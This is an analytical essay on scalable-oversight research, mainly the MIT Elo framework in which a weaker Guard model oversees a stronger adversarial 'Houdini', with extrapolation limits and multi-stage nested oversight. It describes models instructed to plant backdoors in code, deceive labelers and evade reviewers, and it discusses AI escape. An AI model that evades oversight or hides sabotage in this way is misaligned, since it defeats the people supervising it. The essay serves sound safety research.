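The MIT group bases two recommendations for designing oversight on the four games. The Guard's line should start higher than Houdini's, so that the task favors the overseer. It should also be steep and Houdini's shallow, so that progress in general capability helps the overseer more than its opponent.

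A head start alone won't last. Suppose a model playing both roles is rated $L$ points higher as Guard than as Houdini, and the slopes are $m_G$ and $m_H$, with Houdini's the steeper. The lead disappears when general Elo has risen by

$$\frac{L}{m_H-m_G}$$

If Guard skill leads by 300 points and the slopes are 0.2 for Guard and 1.7 for Houdini, Houdini skill catches up after a gain of 200 points in general Elo, which is less than the gap between the weakest and strongest models in the study. In its LessWrong summary, the group concludes that a future model could be better as Houdini than as Guard in Backdoor Code, assuming that neither skill soon levels off. The group's finding about concealment makes that assumption doubtful, because a Houdini that improves only by producing working backdoors more often must stop improving once it produces one every time.

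The advice also requires that the Guard be penalized for false alarms, a condition the group doesn't state. Otherwise, the easiest way to raise the Guard's line is to let the Guard flag everything. Mafia has such a penalty, since each wrong vote removes a villager, and a judge in Debate must choose one of the two answers.

Backdoor Code's slopes neither support nor undermine the advice, because one measures programming and the other comes from Guards that never received clean code. The Guard's rise in Wargames is encouraging but depends on a single narrator. Mafia supports the advice better because its steeper villager line matches the direction of AmongUs-X's self-play results, although the size of the advantage depends on pitting five villagers against one opponent.

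Debate comes closest to what the group recommends. An earlier version of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* named Debate-like setups as strong candidates for robust oversight, but the current version omits that sentence. Debate's Houdini line may be flat only because two copies of one model cancel each other out, but a designer wants that cancellation, as long as the second copy really argues for the other side.

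## How success falls as the gap widens, and how far the fits reach

The fourth step of the method converts the fitted lines into a probability that oversight succeeds. The arithmetic is simple for a single stage, with one Guard and one Houdini. But its inputs come from models with similar general Elo, while the most important predictions concern models whose general Elo differs widely.

### The single-stage formula

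Suppose a Guard has general Elo $g$ and Houdini has $g+\Delta$, so that $\Delta$ is the general gap. On the climbing part of both curves, their domain ratings are

$$E_G=b_G+m_G\,g,\qquad E_H=b_H+m_H\,(g+\Delta)$$

where $m_G$ and $m_H$ are the slopes and $b_G$ and $b_H$ set the heights of the lines. Subtracting Houdini's rating from the Guard's and dividing by 400 gives the log-odds of success:

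$$\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{a-m_H\,\Delta}{400},\qquad a=(b_G-b_H)+(m_G-m_H)\,g$$

Here $a$ is the Guard's edge, the number of points by which the Guard outrates a Houdini of equal general Elo, and it is negative in games that favor Houdini. The domain gap is $m_H\Delta-a$.

The success rates below follow from the formula. The edges and slopes are invented, and none of these cases comes from the MIT paper.

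| Guard's edge $a$ | Houdini slope $m_H$ | Gap of 100 | Gap of 400 | Gap of 1,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 46% | 36% | 19% |
| 0 | 1 | 36% | 9.1% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 2 | 24% | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| 200 | 0.25 | 73% | 64% | 43% |
| 200 | 1 | 64% | 24% | 1.0% |

An edge adds the same number of points to the Guard's side at every gap, while the slope subtracts more points as the gap widens. The Guard's chance of success falls to 50% at a gap of $a/m_H$. With an edge of 200 points, that gap is 200 points for a slope of 1 and 800 points for a slope of 0.25. Someone designing an oversight task for a narrow gap could therefore concentrate on the edge. The slope matters more for a wide gap, since halving it from 1 to 0.5 gains the Guard 50 points at a gap of 100 and 500 points at a gap of 1,000.

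### One gap, several success rates

The edge depends on the Guard's own level unless the two slopes are equal, so the gap alone doesn't determine the success rate. The next table applies the formula to two invented games at a constant gap of 400. For a Guard at 1,100, the edge is 0 in the first game and 300 in the second.

| Guard's general Elo | Houdini's general Elo | Success if $m_G=1.5$, $m_H=1$ | Success if $m_G=0.2$, $m_H=1.7$ |
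|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,100 | 1,500 | 9.1% | 10% |
| 1,300 | 1,700 | 15% | 2.0% |
| 1,500 | 1,900 | 24% | 0.4% |

The two games look almost equally hard for the weakest Guard, but the strongest Guard's odds of success are about 90 times higher in the first game than in the second. A success rate "at a gap of 400" is therefore incomplete without the Guard's position on the scale.

The effect of a wider gap also depends on which player's general Elo changes. Each point added to Houdini's general Elo lowers the Guard's rating relative to Houdini's by $m_H$ points, while each point taken from the Guard's general Elo lowers it by $m_G$. In Debate, where Houdini's line is flat, only a weaker judge would lower the success rate.

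According to the LessWrong summary of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, the win probability for the paper's games quickly decays to 0 beyond a gap of about 1,000 Arena points. If a game's Houdini line were exactly flat, a fixed Guard would have the same chance of winning at any gap, even without extra stages, so this decay could happen only if the gap widened through a weaker Guard. If the predicted win probability for Debate falls as the gap widens with a fixed Guard, its fitted Houdini line must therefore rise at least slightly.

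### The gaps in the data

The tested models have Chatbot Arena scores from 1,103 to 1,377, so no pairing in the study has a gap of more than 274 points. Of the 196 possible pairings of 14 models, 14 match a model with its own copy and 91 have the stronger model as Guard. Only the remaining 91 have a weaker model overseeing a stronger one, which is the case the study is about. Debate and Wargames, with 13 models each, have 78 such pairings each.

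Of these 91 gaps, 53 are 100 points or less and only eight are more than 200. In all eight of those pairings, one of the three strongest models is Houdini and one of the four weakest is Guard, so all the direct evidence about gaps above 200 comes from seven models.

The remaining pairings still contribute to the fit, because every game helps to locate one point on each line. But a prediction at a gap of 400 requires extending Houdini's line beyond the tested models. With the weakest tested model as Guard, Houdini would have to score 1,503, which is 126 points above the strongest tested model. With ChatGPT-4o-latest as Guard, it would have to score 1,777. At a gap of 1,000, Houdini would have to score at least 2,103.

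The 14 models were all available by April 2025, and the leading systems in October 2026 are several generations newer. Subtracting 1,377 from a current leaderboard score can give the wrong distance between these newer systems and the tested range. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) warns that an Elo rating is meaningful only relative to the exact pool of models that produced it. The whole scale may have shifted by the time a new model appears.

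Votes between a current model and the version of ChatGPT-4o-latest that the study used would show how far the current model is outside the tested range, on the study's own scale. A model that wins 64% of those votes is 100 points outside the range, one that wins 76% is 200 points outside, and one that wins 91% is 400 points outside.

A gap of 1,000 points would mean that voters prefer the stronger model 997 times in 1,000. Arena may be unable to measure such a preference directly. If one request in ten is so easy that voters choose between the answers at random, no model can win more than 95% of the votes against another, which corresponds to a lead of 512 points. Two models could still be placed 1,000 points apart on the leaderboard by adding up smaller leads over models in between, but that would rely on the additivity assumption across a very large gap.

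### How an error in the slope grows

If the edge is exactly right but the Houdini slope is off by $\delta$, the predicted log-odds are off by $\delta\Delta/400$, so the error grows in proportion to the gap. The table gives the true success rate when the prediction is 50% and the slope is wrong in either direction. These ranges are calculated from the formula, and the MIT paper doesn't report them.

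| Error in $m_H$ | Gap of 100 | Gap of 274 | Gap of 400 | Gap of 1,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 49–51% | 46–54% | 44–56% | 36–64% |
| 0.25 | 46–54% | 40–60% | 36–64% | 19–81% |
| 0.50 | 43–57% | 31–69% | 24–76% | 5–95% |

It is quite possible that the slope is off by 0.25. With 14 models spread out as these are, its 95% margin would be about ±0.25 if the models' ratings were typically 33 points off the line. Sampling noise alone accounts for about 14 of those points for a Guard in Wargames, and each model's strengths and weaknesses add more. The same scatter would make the edge uncertain, especially for a Guard near either end of the range.

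Percentage ranges look narrower when the prediction is close to 0 or 100%, but the error in the odds is just as large. At a gap of 1,000, an error of 0.25 multiplies or divides the odds by 4.2. If the predicted success rate is 1%, the actual rate could then be anywhere from 0.24% to 4.1%. The same factor applies to a small predicted failure rate, which a safety limit would be based on.

An earlier version of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* replaced slightly negative fitted slopes with zero, on the grounds that they were probably artifacts of essentially flat lines. This is sensible, since a negative Houdini slope would mean that smarter systems are easier to oversee without limit. But the adjustment corrects only errors that push a slope below zero. If the fitted slope is 0 and the true slope is 0.1, a predicted success rate of 50% would actually be 36% at a gap of 1,000.

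### Curves that bend outside the range

The slope table applies only if both lines stay straight. The MIT group's model of skill has a plateau at the top, but the earlier version of the paper predicts success rates for its four games on the assumption that neither side's rating levels off.

A straight-line fit that misses a plateau puts the Guard's chance of winning too low when Houdini has nearly mastered the game, and too high when the Guard itself is past the point where more intelligence helps. In a game with an edge of 0 and both slopes equal to 1, straight lines give the Guard a 9.1% chance at a gap of 400. If Houdini's skill stops rising at 1,500, a Guard at 1,300 has a 24% chance at that gap and at any larger one. If Guard skill stops rising at 1,300 instead, a Guard at 1,500 has only a 3.1% chance against a Houdini at 1,900.

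For a Guard within the tested range, the main concern is a bend in Houdini's line. This is most likely in Backdoor Code, because Houdini can't do better than a working backdoor every time. The line could also steepen if more capable Houdinis began to hide their backdoors better as well, since their ratings would then climb for a second reason. The Double ReLU can't represent this steepening because it has only one slope between its plateaus.

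The group addresses the problem of plateaus with a case analysis in the paper's appendix, which the group says allows plateaus to be ignored when choosing the number of stages. This simplifies the optimization once the plateaus have been located, but it doesn't help to find any that lie above the tested range.

### Adversaries that only follow instructions

The Houdinis in all four games were ordinary models that were given instructions in a prompt and had no training to win. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* acknowledges that prompting may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. The group relied on prompting because many of the models are proprietary and it couldn't fine-tune them, whereas it could prompt every model in the same way.

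The effect on the predictions depends on which models gain most from training. If training added 200 points to every Houdini's rating, each Guard's edge would fall by 200 and the slope would stay the same. The Guard would then win 24% of contests that had been even, whatever the gap. But a capable model may learn more from the same training than a weak one. If the gain rose from 50 points for the weakest of the 14 models to 150 for the strongest, the Houdini slope would increase by 0.36, and the forecasts would get worse as the gap widened.

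Guards would benefit from training too, and an organization has more freedom to train its overseer than an escaping system has to train itself. Nobody has measured which side would gain more in these games. The group's practical objection applies to only some of the 14 models, because eight have publicly available weights. These eight span 152 points of general Elo, from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.3 70B. Training each of them as Houdini in a single game would at least show whether training shifts the line or changes its slope.

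The lie-detector experiments by Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI are useful here because their models learn to deceive during training. A fallible labeler compares pairs of responses and sometimes prefers a convincing falsehood, so training rewards lies the labeler misses. The overseer is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether a response is deceptive.

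Undetected deception fell with model size in both families the team tested, Llama 3 (1 to 405 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (0.6 to 32 billion). The decline was statistically significant when the team set the detector to catch at least 80% of deceptive responses, and noisier at less strict settings. At the strictest setting, Llama's rate of undetected deception fell from 34% to 14%, which would be a gain of about 200 Elo points for the overseer if each undetected lie counted as a Houdini win.

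However, that gain is part of the edge in the single-stage formula, not the slope. The detector reads the same model that produces the lies, so a larger model gives it better material and the two improve together. This suggests that an overseer with access to a system's internals can keep up as the system grows. But the experiment has no separate, weaker Guard, so it doesn't show how success changes with the gap.

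The training was also not fully adversarial, because Hollinsworth and colleagues used the detector only when labeling data, partly to reduce the chance that the model would learn to disguise its activations. Every lie in their dataset can be identified from the conversation, so a monitor that just reads the text would do better than the probe.

The same study shows how a fitted overseer can fail on data unlike the data it was fitted to. With the detector set to catch 90% of lies, it wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest responses from Llama 70B and 1.9% from Qwen 32B when its training data came from the same dataset as the responses. Detectors trained on two other datasets caught lies about as well, but wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% of Llama's honest responses and 43% to 67% of Qwen's. A developer who had only the same-dataset results could not have predicted these increases from them, particularly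 for Qwen.

### Forecasts from Arena ratings

The Elo curves haven't been tested in a comparable way. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* describes how well its curves fit the models it used, but it doesn't describe any experiment that predicted results for held-out models and then checked the predictions.

Pimpale and colleagues did run such a test on a closely related method. They wanted to forecast how language models would score on benchmarks, and one of their approaches used a model's Arena rating $z$ to predict its score $y$:

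$$y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(cz+d)}}$$

The constants $c$ and $d$ come from fitting the curve to models with known scores. Apart from the base of the logarithm, the curve is the Elo formula for a player whose skill rises linearly with general Elo and who faces a fixed opponent, in this case the benchmark. A test of the curve is therefore indirect evidence about the linear relation between general Elo and one player's skill in an oversight game.

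The team sorted 38 models by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. It fitted the curve to the oldest group to predict the second group's scores, then to the two oldest to predict the third's, and then to the three oldest to predict the newest's. Across six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following, predictions from Arena ratings had a typical error of 8.0 percentage points, compared with 10.2 for predictions from the amount of training computation and 14.6 for predictions from release date alone. The best predictor was a summary of each model's results on the other benchmarks, with an error of 6.8 points.

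An error of 8 points near the middle of the scale corresponds to about 56 Elo points, so a model's Arena rating is a reasonable guide to its score on a fixed test. Forecasting further ahead was less reliable. Pimpale and colleagues predicted the best models' Arena ratings from their release dates, then predicted scores from those ratings, with an error of 9.5 points. When they started from training computation instead, the error was 19.7 points, worse than when they predicted scores without the Arena rating. These forecasting errors are noisy and based on few models.

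Two differences limit what this implies for oversight. Houdini tries to win, while a benchmark doesn't change its questions to defeat the model. The oversight method also has to extrapolate two lines, where Pimpale and colleagues had one. In addition, each of their tests looked only one group of models ahead. A 2025 study of automated attacks on language models found that attacks succeed less often as the target's capability lead over the attacker grows. This supports using the capability gap as a predictor, but it doesn't test the MIT curves.

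An Arena rating can't predict how much a model's performance will vary with its tools and instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with the simple setup used by Pimpale and colleagues, while the best public system built on the same model solved 62.2%. If these were win rates against the same opponent, the difference would be about 210 rating points, with no change in the model's general Elo. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% for models with the simple setup and 87% for models with the best available one. An oversight forecast would also need separate forecasts for different setups of both players, since a Houdini with elaborate tools may face a Guard that has only a prompt.

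### What a held-out test would involve

The MIT group could run the easiest test with win rates it already has. It would fit the lines to the 11 models rated at or below 1,271, then predict how the three stronger models did as Guard and as Houdini. The prediction for ChatGPT-4o-latest would reach 106 points beyond the fitted range. The test would detect little besides a large departure from the lines. If models typically fall 33 points from the line, the 95% margin on the ChatGPT-4o-latest prediction would be about ±115 rating points.

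New models would allow a much stronger test. Before any games, the researchers would publish the fitted slopes and a predicted win rate for every pairing of a new model with an old one. They would then play the games under the original rules and compare the results with the predictions. The researchers adjusted Wargames after seeing its results, and publishing first would rule that out.

Such a test could now check the 400-point prediction directly. With Llama 3.2 3B as Guard, a 400-point gap requires a new model 126 points above ChatGPT-4o-latest, which means one that wins about 67% of votes against it. Researchers can still run Llama 3.2 3B because its weights are public. With 100 games per pairing, the standard error would be about 3 or 4 percentage points, small enough to distinguish the 9% success rate expected if the Houdini line stays straight from the 24% expected if it flattens at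 1,300. The test would need several new models because any single one might lie well off the line.

The predictions should also have to be more accurate than a simple baseline that assumes every new model is exactly as good at the game as ChatGPT-4o-latest. If the baseline predicted the results equally well, the slopes would have no demonstrated value outside the tested range, however well they fit inside it. Some of the new models should be reasoning models, because the original 14 include none.

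The earlier version of the paper calls the work a small first step and leaves open whether scalable oversight will work in the real world. It says the answer depends on finding the slopes and offsets for oversight methods that practitioners plan to use. This is a reasonable defense of the framework, since anyone can refit the curves for a new game. It helps less if a reader wants to use the published numbers, and refitting alone wouldn't show whether the new lines can be extended beyond the data.

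### Choosing the failure rate in advance

Another approach avoids the extrapolation by setting a failure rate and adjusting the system until it meets it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply this to AI agents that carry out a sequence of tasks. At each step the agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility $U$. One of them is a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing, which the method assumes to be harmless. A panel of weaker overseers scores every action, and the penalty $D$ for an action is the total amount by which its scores differ from those of the baseline. The system takes the action with the highest value of

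$$U-\lambda D$$

where $\lambda$ is the level of caution. After each step, the system learns whether the action did harm and updates

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta(\ell-r)$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 after a harmful action and 0 otherwise, $r$ is the target failure rate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\eta=0.3$ and a target of 5%, one failure raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and one success lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen successes therefore cancel one failure, and the failure rate settles at about one in 20.

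The method comes with a proof. Let $\bar\lambda$ be the level of caution at which the agent always falls back on the baseline, and $\lambda_0$ the starting level. After $T$ steps, the average failure rate is at most

$$r+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{T}$$

For example, if $\bar\lambda$ is 1 higher than the starting level and $\eta$ is 0.3, the excess over the target after 300 steps is no more than 1.4 percentage points. The bound holds for any sequence of tasks, including one that an adversary chooses, so it does not depend on a curve relating skill to general capability.

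Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed the patches, each with only four randomly chosen files from the project for context.

| Policy | Patches accepted with a vulnerability | Problems solved |
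|---|---:|---:|
| Always take the minimal patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always take the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The failure rates stay close to their targets, but at a target of 5%, the system solves only 2.3 percentage points more problems than it would by always taking the minimal patch, out of a possible 17. Under this method, weak overseers don't raise the failure rate, but if they can barely tell a harmful action from the baseline, $\lambda$ has to be larger and the agent does less useful work. A wider capability gap would probably lower the values in the last column of the table, and a version of the Elo analysis could measure how fast they fall.

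The adversary in this experiment also followed instructions and had no training in evading the reviewers. That matters less for the failure rate than in the MIT study, because the controller would become more cautious if the adversary were more skillful. In a variant where the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, the failure rate stayed within about two percentage points of its target.

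The controller can respond only to failures that somebody discovers. In the experiment, the researchers knew which patches contained a vulnerability because they had requested the vulnerabilities. Overman and Bayati prove that the guarantee weakens only gradually when feedback is noisy or late, but they acknowledge that real feedback may be sparse or come from a judge that makes mistakes.

They also say that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run average. At a target of one failure in 10,000 tasks, the controller would have only about one failure per 10,000 tasks to learn from. If that failure is a system escaping its developer, there may be no later task on which to be more careful.

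## Dividing the gap into stages

A Guard that would almost certainly lose to a Houdini 800 points above it may still do well against one only 200 points above it. Nested oversight therefore has the Guard oversee a somewhat stronger model, which then serves as the Guard for a third, and so on up to the target. In the last step of its method, the MIT group calculates how many stages make the whole chain most likely to succeed.

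### Earlier versions of the idea

In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, a person and a model together supervise the model's next version. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for a human who answers a question with access to a model $M$. In one variant, $M$ learns to imitate $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, and $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ also inspects $M$ whenever the training target changes. Because the overseer has access to $M$, it improves as $M$ does.

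Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling in the same year. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it as a process in which models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and each more capable generation helps train a more powerful one. In OpenAI's similar Superalignment plan of 2023, a roughly human-level automated researcher would help evaluate and oversee stronger systems.

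The MIT group equates nested oversight with what Shah, Irpan and colleagues call "bootstrapping" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They assume that supervision gets harder as the capability gap widens, so their plan for Google DeepMind doesn't rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems. *Safety Cases* (2024) also uses the word "bootstrapping", for making a weaker, safe system more capable by speeding it up or organizing many copies of it into a "bureaucracy". According to the paper, this would probably preserve the system's safety only up to a certain point.

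The Elo model simplifies these proposals by treating the Guard as a single unaided model. An amplified overseer is a person with a model's help, or many copies working together, and may be more capable than the one model it inspects. That help would add to the Guard's advantage over an equally capable Houdini, but the four oversight games don't measure by how much.

### Multiplying the stages

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* divides the general gap $\Delta$ into $n$ equal steps. The starting Guard, at general Elo $g$, faces a Houdini at $g+\Delta/n$. A Guard at $g+\Delta/n$ then faces a Houdini at $g+2\Delta/n$, and so on until the Houdini is the target. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall success probability is the product of the stage probabilities.

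If both slopes are 1, every stage has the same rating difference. With $D$ for the domain gap between the starting Guard and the target, the product is

$$P(n)=\left(1+10^{\left(D-\Delta+\Delta/n\right)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

The Guard's edge is $a=\Delta-D$, so the exponent is just the length of a stage minus the edge, divided by 400. More stages make each one easier but also give the chain more chances to fail. These are the results for a general gap of 400 points:

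| Stages | Each stage, $D=0$ | Whole chain, $D=0$ | Each stage, $D=400$ | Whole chain, $D=400$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 57.7% | 24.0% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 55.7% | 31.7% | 3.2% |

In the first game, the Guard has a 400-point edge, and two stages are best. In the second, it has no edge, and every added stage lowers the chance of success.

### When an intermediate model helps

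A simple condition decides whether an intermediate model $M$ improves on a single stage. The paper doesn't give it, but it follows from the Elo formula alone, whatever the shape of the curves. Let $Y$ be Houdini's odds of winning the single stage, $y_1$ and $y_2$ its odds in the two shorter stages, and $r$ its odds when $M$ plays both roles. Adding up the rating differences gives $y_1y_2=rY$. The two stages succeed with probability $1/[(1+y_1)(1+y_2)]$ and the single stage with probability $1/(1+Y)$, so two stages are better if

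$$y_1+y_2<(1-r)\,Y$$

This is possible only if $r$ is below 1, so the intermediate model must win more than half its games as Guard against its own copy.

The MIT group could check this with its existing win-rate tables, without fitting a curve. A table of 14 models contains 364 sets of three. For each set, the group could multiply the weakest model's win rate against the middle one by the middle one's win rate against the strongest, then compare the product with the weakest model's win rate against the strongest. This would test the arithmetic of staging, but not whether the middle model would be a faithful Guard.

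For slopes of 1 and an intermediate model halfway up, the condition becomes

$$r<1-2\times10^{-\Delta/800}$$

The right-hand side is negative for any gap under about 241 points, so two stages never help there, however strong the Guard's edge. Above that, the required edge falls quickly:

| General gap | Edge needed for two stages to beat one | Guard's win rate against an equal Houdini |
|---:|---:|---:|
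| 241 or less | None is enough | |
| 274 | 416 | 92% |
| 400 | 174 | 73% |
| 600 | 76 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 21 | 53% |

With slopes of 1, staging a 274-point gap (the widest in the MIT data) would be worthwhile only in a game where the Guard beats an equal opponent more than 90% of the time. Nested oversight therefore helps mostly at wider gaps, where the success rates are extrapolated.

If both slopes equal some other number $m$, the same results hold with $m\Delta$ in place of $\Delta$. For example, slopes of 2 would lower the 241-point threshold to about 120 points. When the slopes are equal, the success rate also has a single peak as the number of stages grows, so if two stages don't beat one, no larger number will.

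### The best number of stages

The paper searches numerically for the best number of stages, from 1 to 20, and proves three results for slopes of 1.

In the simplest case, the domain gap equals the general gap, so the Guard has no advantage and one stage is always best. If $y$ is Houdini's odds in each of $n > 1$ stages, its odds in a single stage are $y^n$. The Guard wins all $n$ stages with probability $1/(1+y)^n$, which is always lower than its probability of winning the single stage, $1/(1+y^n)$.

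One stage is also best as the domain gap grows without limit and the game becomes hopeless for the Guard. Between these two cases, the paper reports only that one stage "appears" best when the game favors Houdini. The same algebra confirms this, because if Houdini is ahead at equal general Elo, its single-stage odds are smaller than $y^n$, so the single stage compares even more favorably with the chain.

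A similar argument explains a pattern in the paper's plots for unequal slopes, where one stage is always best once the domain gap exceeds the general gap multiplied by the average of the two slopes. When the two are equal, a model halfway up the gap is equally good as Guard and as Houdini. The intermediate models in an equally spaced chain lie symmetrically around the halfway point, so if the Guard has no edge at that point, their edges and deficits can't add up to an advantage.

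The third result applies when the Guard is far ahead. As $D$ falls toward minus infinity, the best number of stages approaches

$$n^*=\frac{\Delta\ln 10}{400}\approx\frac{\Delta}{174}$$

For a gap of 1,500 points, the formula gives an optimum of 8.63 stages, and the numerical search finds nine. When failures are rare, the chain's failure probability is roughly the number of stages times the failure probability of each. Widening the gap covered by each stage reduces the number of stages proportionally but raises the failure probability of each exponentially. The chain is least likely to fail when Houdini's odds at each stage are $e$ (about 2.7) times its odds against an equal Guard.

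The 174-point rule is the limit for a Guard with a large edge, and a Guard with a smaller edge should take longer steps. The next table gives the best spacing for slopes of 1, allowing fractional numbers of stages, and the distance over which the best chain's chance of success halves. The paper reports neither for particular edges, but both follow from its formula.

| Guard's edge | Guard's odds against an equal Houdini | Best stage length | Success per stage | Gap that halves the chain's success |
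|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 262 | 41% | 205 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 199 | 76% | 505 |
| 600 | 32 to 1 | 181 | 92% | 1,460 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 176 | 97% | 4,490 |

A Guard with a 400-point edge beats an equally capable opponent ten times out of eleven. If it faces a gap of 1,000 points, dividing the gap into five stages raises its chance of success from 3% to 25%. But even with staging, that chance halves with roughly every 500 points added to the gap. The number of stages grows with the gap, while the Guard's edge stays constant because its Elo and its opponent's rise at the same rate with capability.

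To keep the chain's failure probability below 1 in 10,000 over a gap of 400 points, the Guard would need an edge of about 1,920 points.

### Why a wider general gap can look helpful

One result, which the paper calls counterintuitive, is that oversight gets easier as the general gap grows if the domain gap stays fixed. If the target Houdini outrates the starting Guard by 400 domain points, a single stage succeeds 9.1% of the time, whatever the general gap. The best chain succeeds 9.1% of the time at a general gap of 400, 33% at 800 and 83% at 1,200.

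This happens because these are three different games. If a Houdini needs 1,200 more points of general Elo to gain the same domain rating, Houdinis with lower general Elo must be weaker at the game. The Guard's edge is 0 in the first game, 400 in the second and 800 in the third, and a larger edge can be used in a chain.

A developer who trains a stronger system doesn't get this benefit. The game stays the same, so the target's domain rating rises along with its general Elo, and the chance of success falls as in the last column of the table.

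### Unequal slopes and plateaus

The equal spacing in the MIT model is a convenience, and it is best only in special cases when the slopes differ. Moving an intermediate model up by one point raises Houdini's rating in the current stage by $m_H$ and the Guard's rating in the next stage by $m_G$. Each change affects the logarithm of the chain's success in proportion to that stage's failure probability $f$. At the best position the two effects cancel:

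$$m_H f_j=m_G f_{j+1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{f_{j+1}}{f_j}=\frac{m_H}{m_G}$$

If Guards gain twice as much from general capability as Houdinis do, each stage should be half as likely to fail as the one before, because taking more risk early provides a better Guard for the rest of the chain. If Houdinis gain more, the later stages should carry more of the risk. The paper doesn't derive this rule.

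In one example, the Guard slope is 2, the Houdini slope is 1, the starting edge is 400 points, and a gap of 1,200 points is divided into four stages. Equal steps of 300 points give failure probabilities of 36%, 9%, 1.8% and 0.3%, and the chain succeeds 57% of the time. Steps of roughly 180, 220, 310 and 490 points give failure probabilities of 22%, 11%, 5.5% and 2.8%, which raises the chain's success rate to 64%. Ten equal steps would raise it to 69% but require six more stages. Uneven spacing is therefore most useful when stages take substantial resources or intermediate models are scarce.

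Plateaus matter more. The case analysis in the paper's appendix covers four situations:

- If the starting Guard is on its upper plateau, smarter Guards are no better, so one stage is best.
- If the starting Guard is on its lower plateau, the problem is the same as if it stood at the foot of the slope.
- If the target Houdini is on its upper plateau, the chain can treat it as standing where the plateau begins.
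- If the target Houdini is on its lower plateau, every weaker Houdini is just as hard to beat, so one stage is best.

These cases leave out a Guard curve that levels off partway between the starting Guard and the target. Suppose both slopes are 1, the edge is 400 points and the gap is 1,000, but Guard skill stops rising 400 points above the starting Guard. Five equal stages then succeed 5% of the time, because the last two add risk without a better Guard than the third stage had. Two stages of 200 points followed by one of 600 succeed 14% of the time. Someone relying on a straight-line fit would have chosen the five equal stages and predicted a success rate of 25%.

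### Whether the stages are independent

The formula takes each stage's success rate from the Elo curves and treats it as independent of earlier stages. The MIT group cautions that it simulated only single steps, that its results don't immediately generalize to multiple steps, and that dependencies between real steps "could compound or attenuate errors".

If all the Guards share a weakness, multiplying the stages' success rates can underestimate how often the whole chain succeeds. A chain breaks if any stage fails, so it breaks less often when the stages fail together than when they fail on separate occasions. Two independent stages that each succeed 76% of the time both succeed 58% of the time, but if they always failed together, both would succeed 76% of the time. Shared blind spots have the opposite effect on a panel of reviewers checking the same work, because they reduce the benefit of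 having several reviewers.

Similarity does more harm within a stage, when the Guard shares Houdini's blind spots. In one example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged answers without access to the correct ones. It marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. The preference for similar models remained statistically significant for all nine judges after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

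Dividing the gap more finely could make this worse. A chain with short steps pairs models of similar capability, and a developer working through its own releases would pair models from the same family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' mistakes overlap substantially more when the models share a developer or base architecture, and when both models are accurate.

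Even a modest drop in the Guards' performance could cancel the benefit of staging. In the example with a 400-point gap and a 400-point edge, two stages raise the chance of success from 50% to 57.7%. If the Guards in the shorter stages did 47 rating points worse because their opponents resembled them, each stage would succeed 71% of the time instead of 76%, and the overall chance would fall back to 50%.

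Using models from different developers in alternate stages might reduce the overlap. Goel and colleagues also found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels gained more when the two were less alike. But each developer would then have to trust an overseer that it didn't build.

Dependencies could also help if later stages repaired earlier mistakes. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), which proposes ways to combine small language models, starts from the same premise that errors multiply along a chain, then adapts von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Restoring stages that correct errors at intervals can keep the total error bounded however long the chain becomes, provided that each one makes fewer errors than have built up since the previous one.

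The Elo model has no restoring stages to correct earlier failures, so its success rate keeps falling as a chain with a constant edge grows longer. Adding one to nested oversight would mean catching and replacing an unfaithful Guard after its promotion. The most trustworthy models for that job are the early ones, but they are also the weakest. If a model has already escaped, no later stage can undo the escape.

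### Whether a model that passes becomes a faithful Guard

In every game, Houdini is instructed to defeat oversight, so the Guard wins by catching or thwarting an adversary. The formula then uses a model with Houdini's general Elo as the next Guard and assumes that it does its honest best. Turning an adversary into an overseer requires a step between the stages that none of the four games includes.

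Training is the usual proposal for aligning the stronger model at each stage. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* describes nested oversight as using trusted models to align stronger ones, and *Confirmation bias* notes that if a weaker system can judge a stronger one accurately, its feedback could improve the stronger system. But a win rate doesn't measure what a model learns from that feedback. A model trained on a Guard's verdicts might learn to be honest, or learn which tricks that Guard misses.

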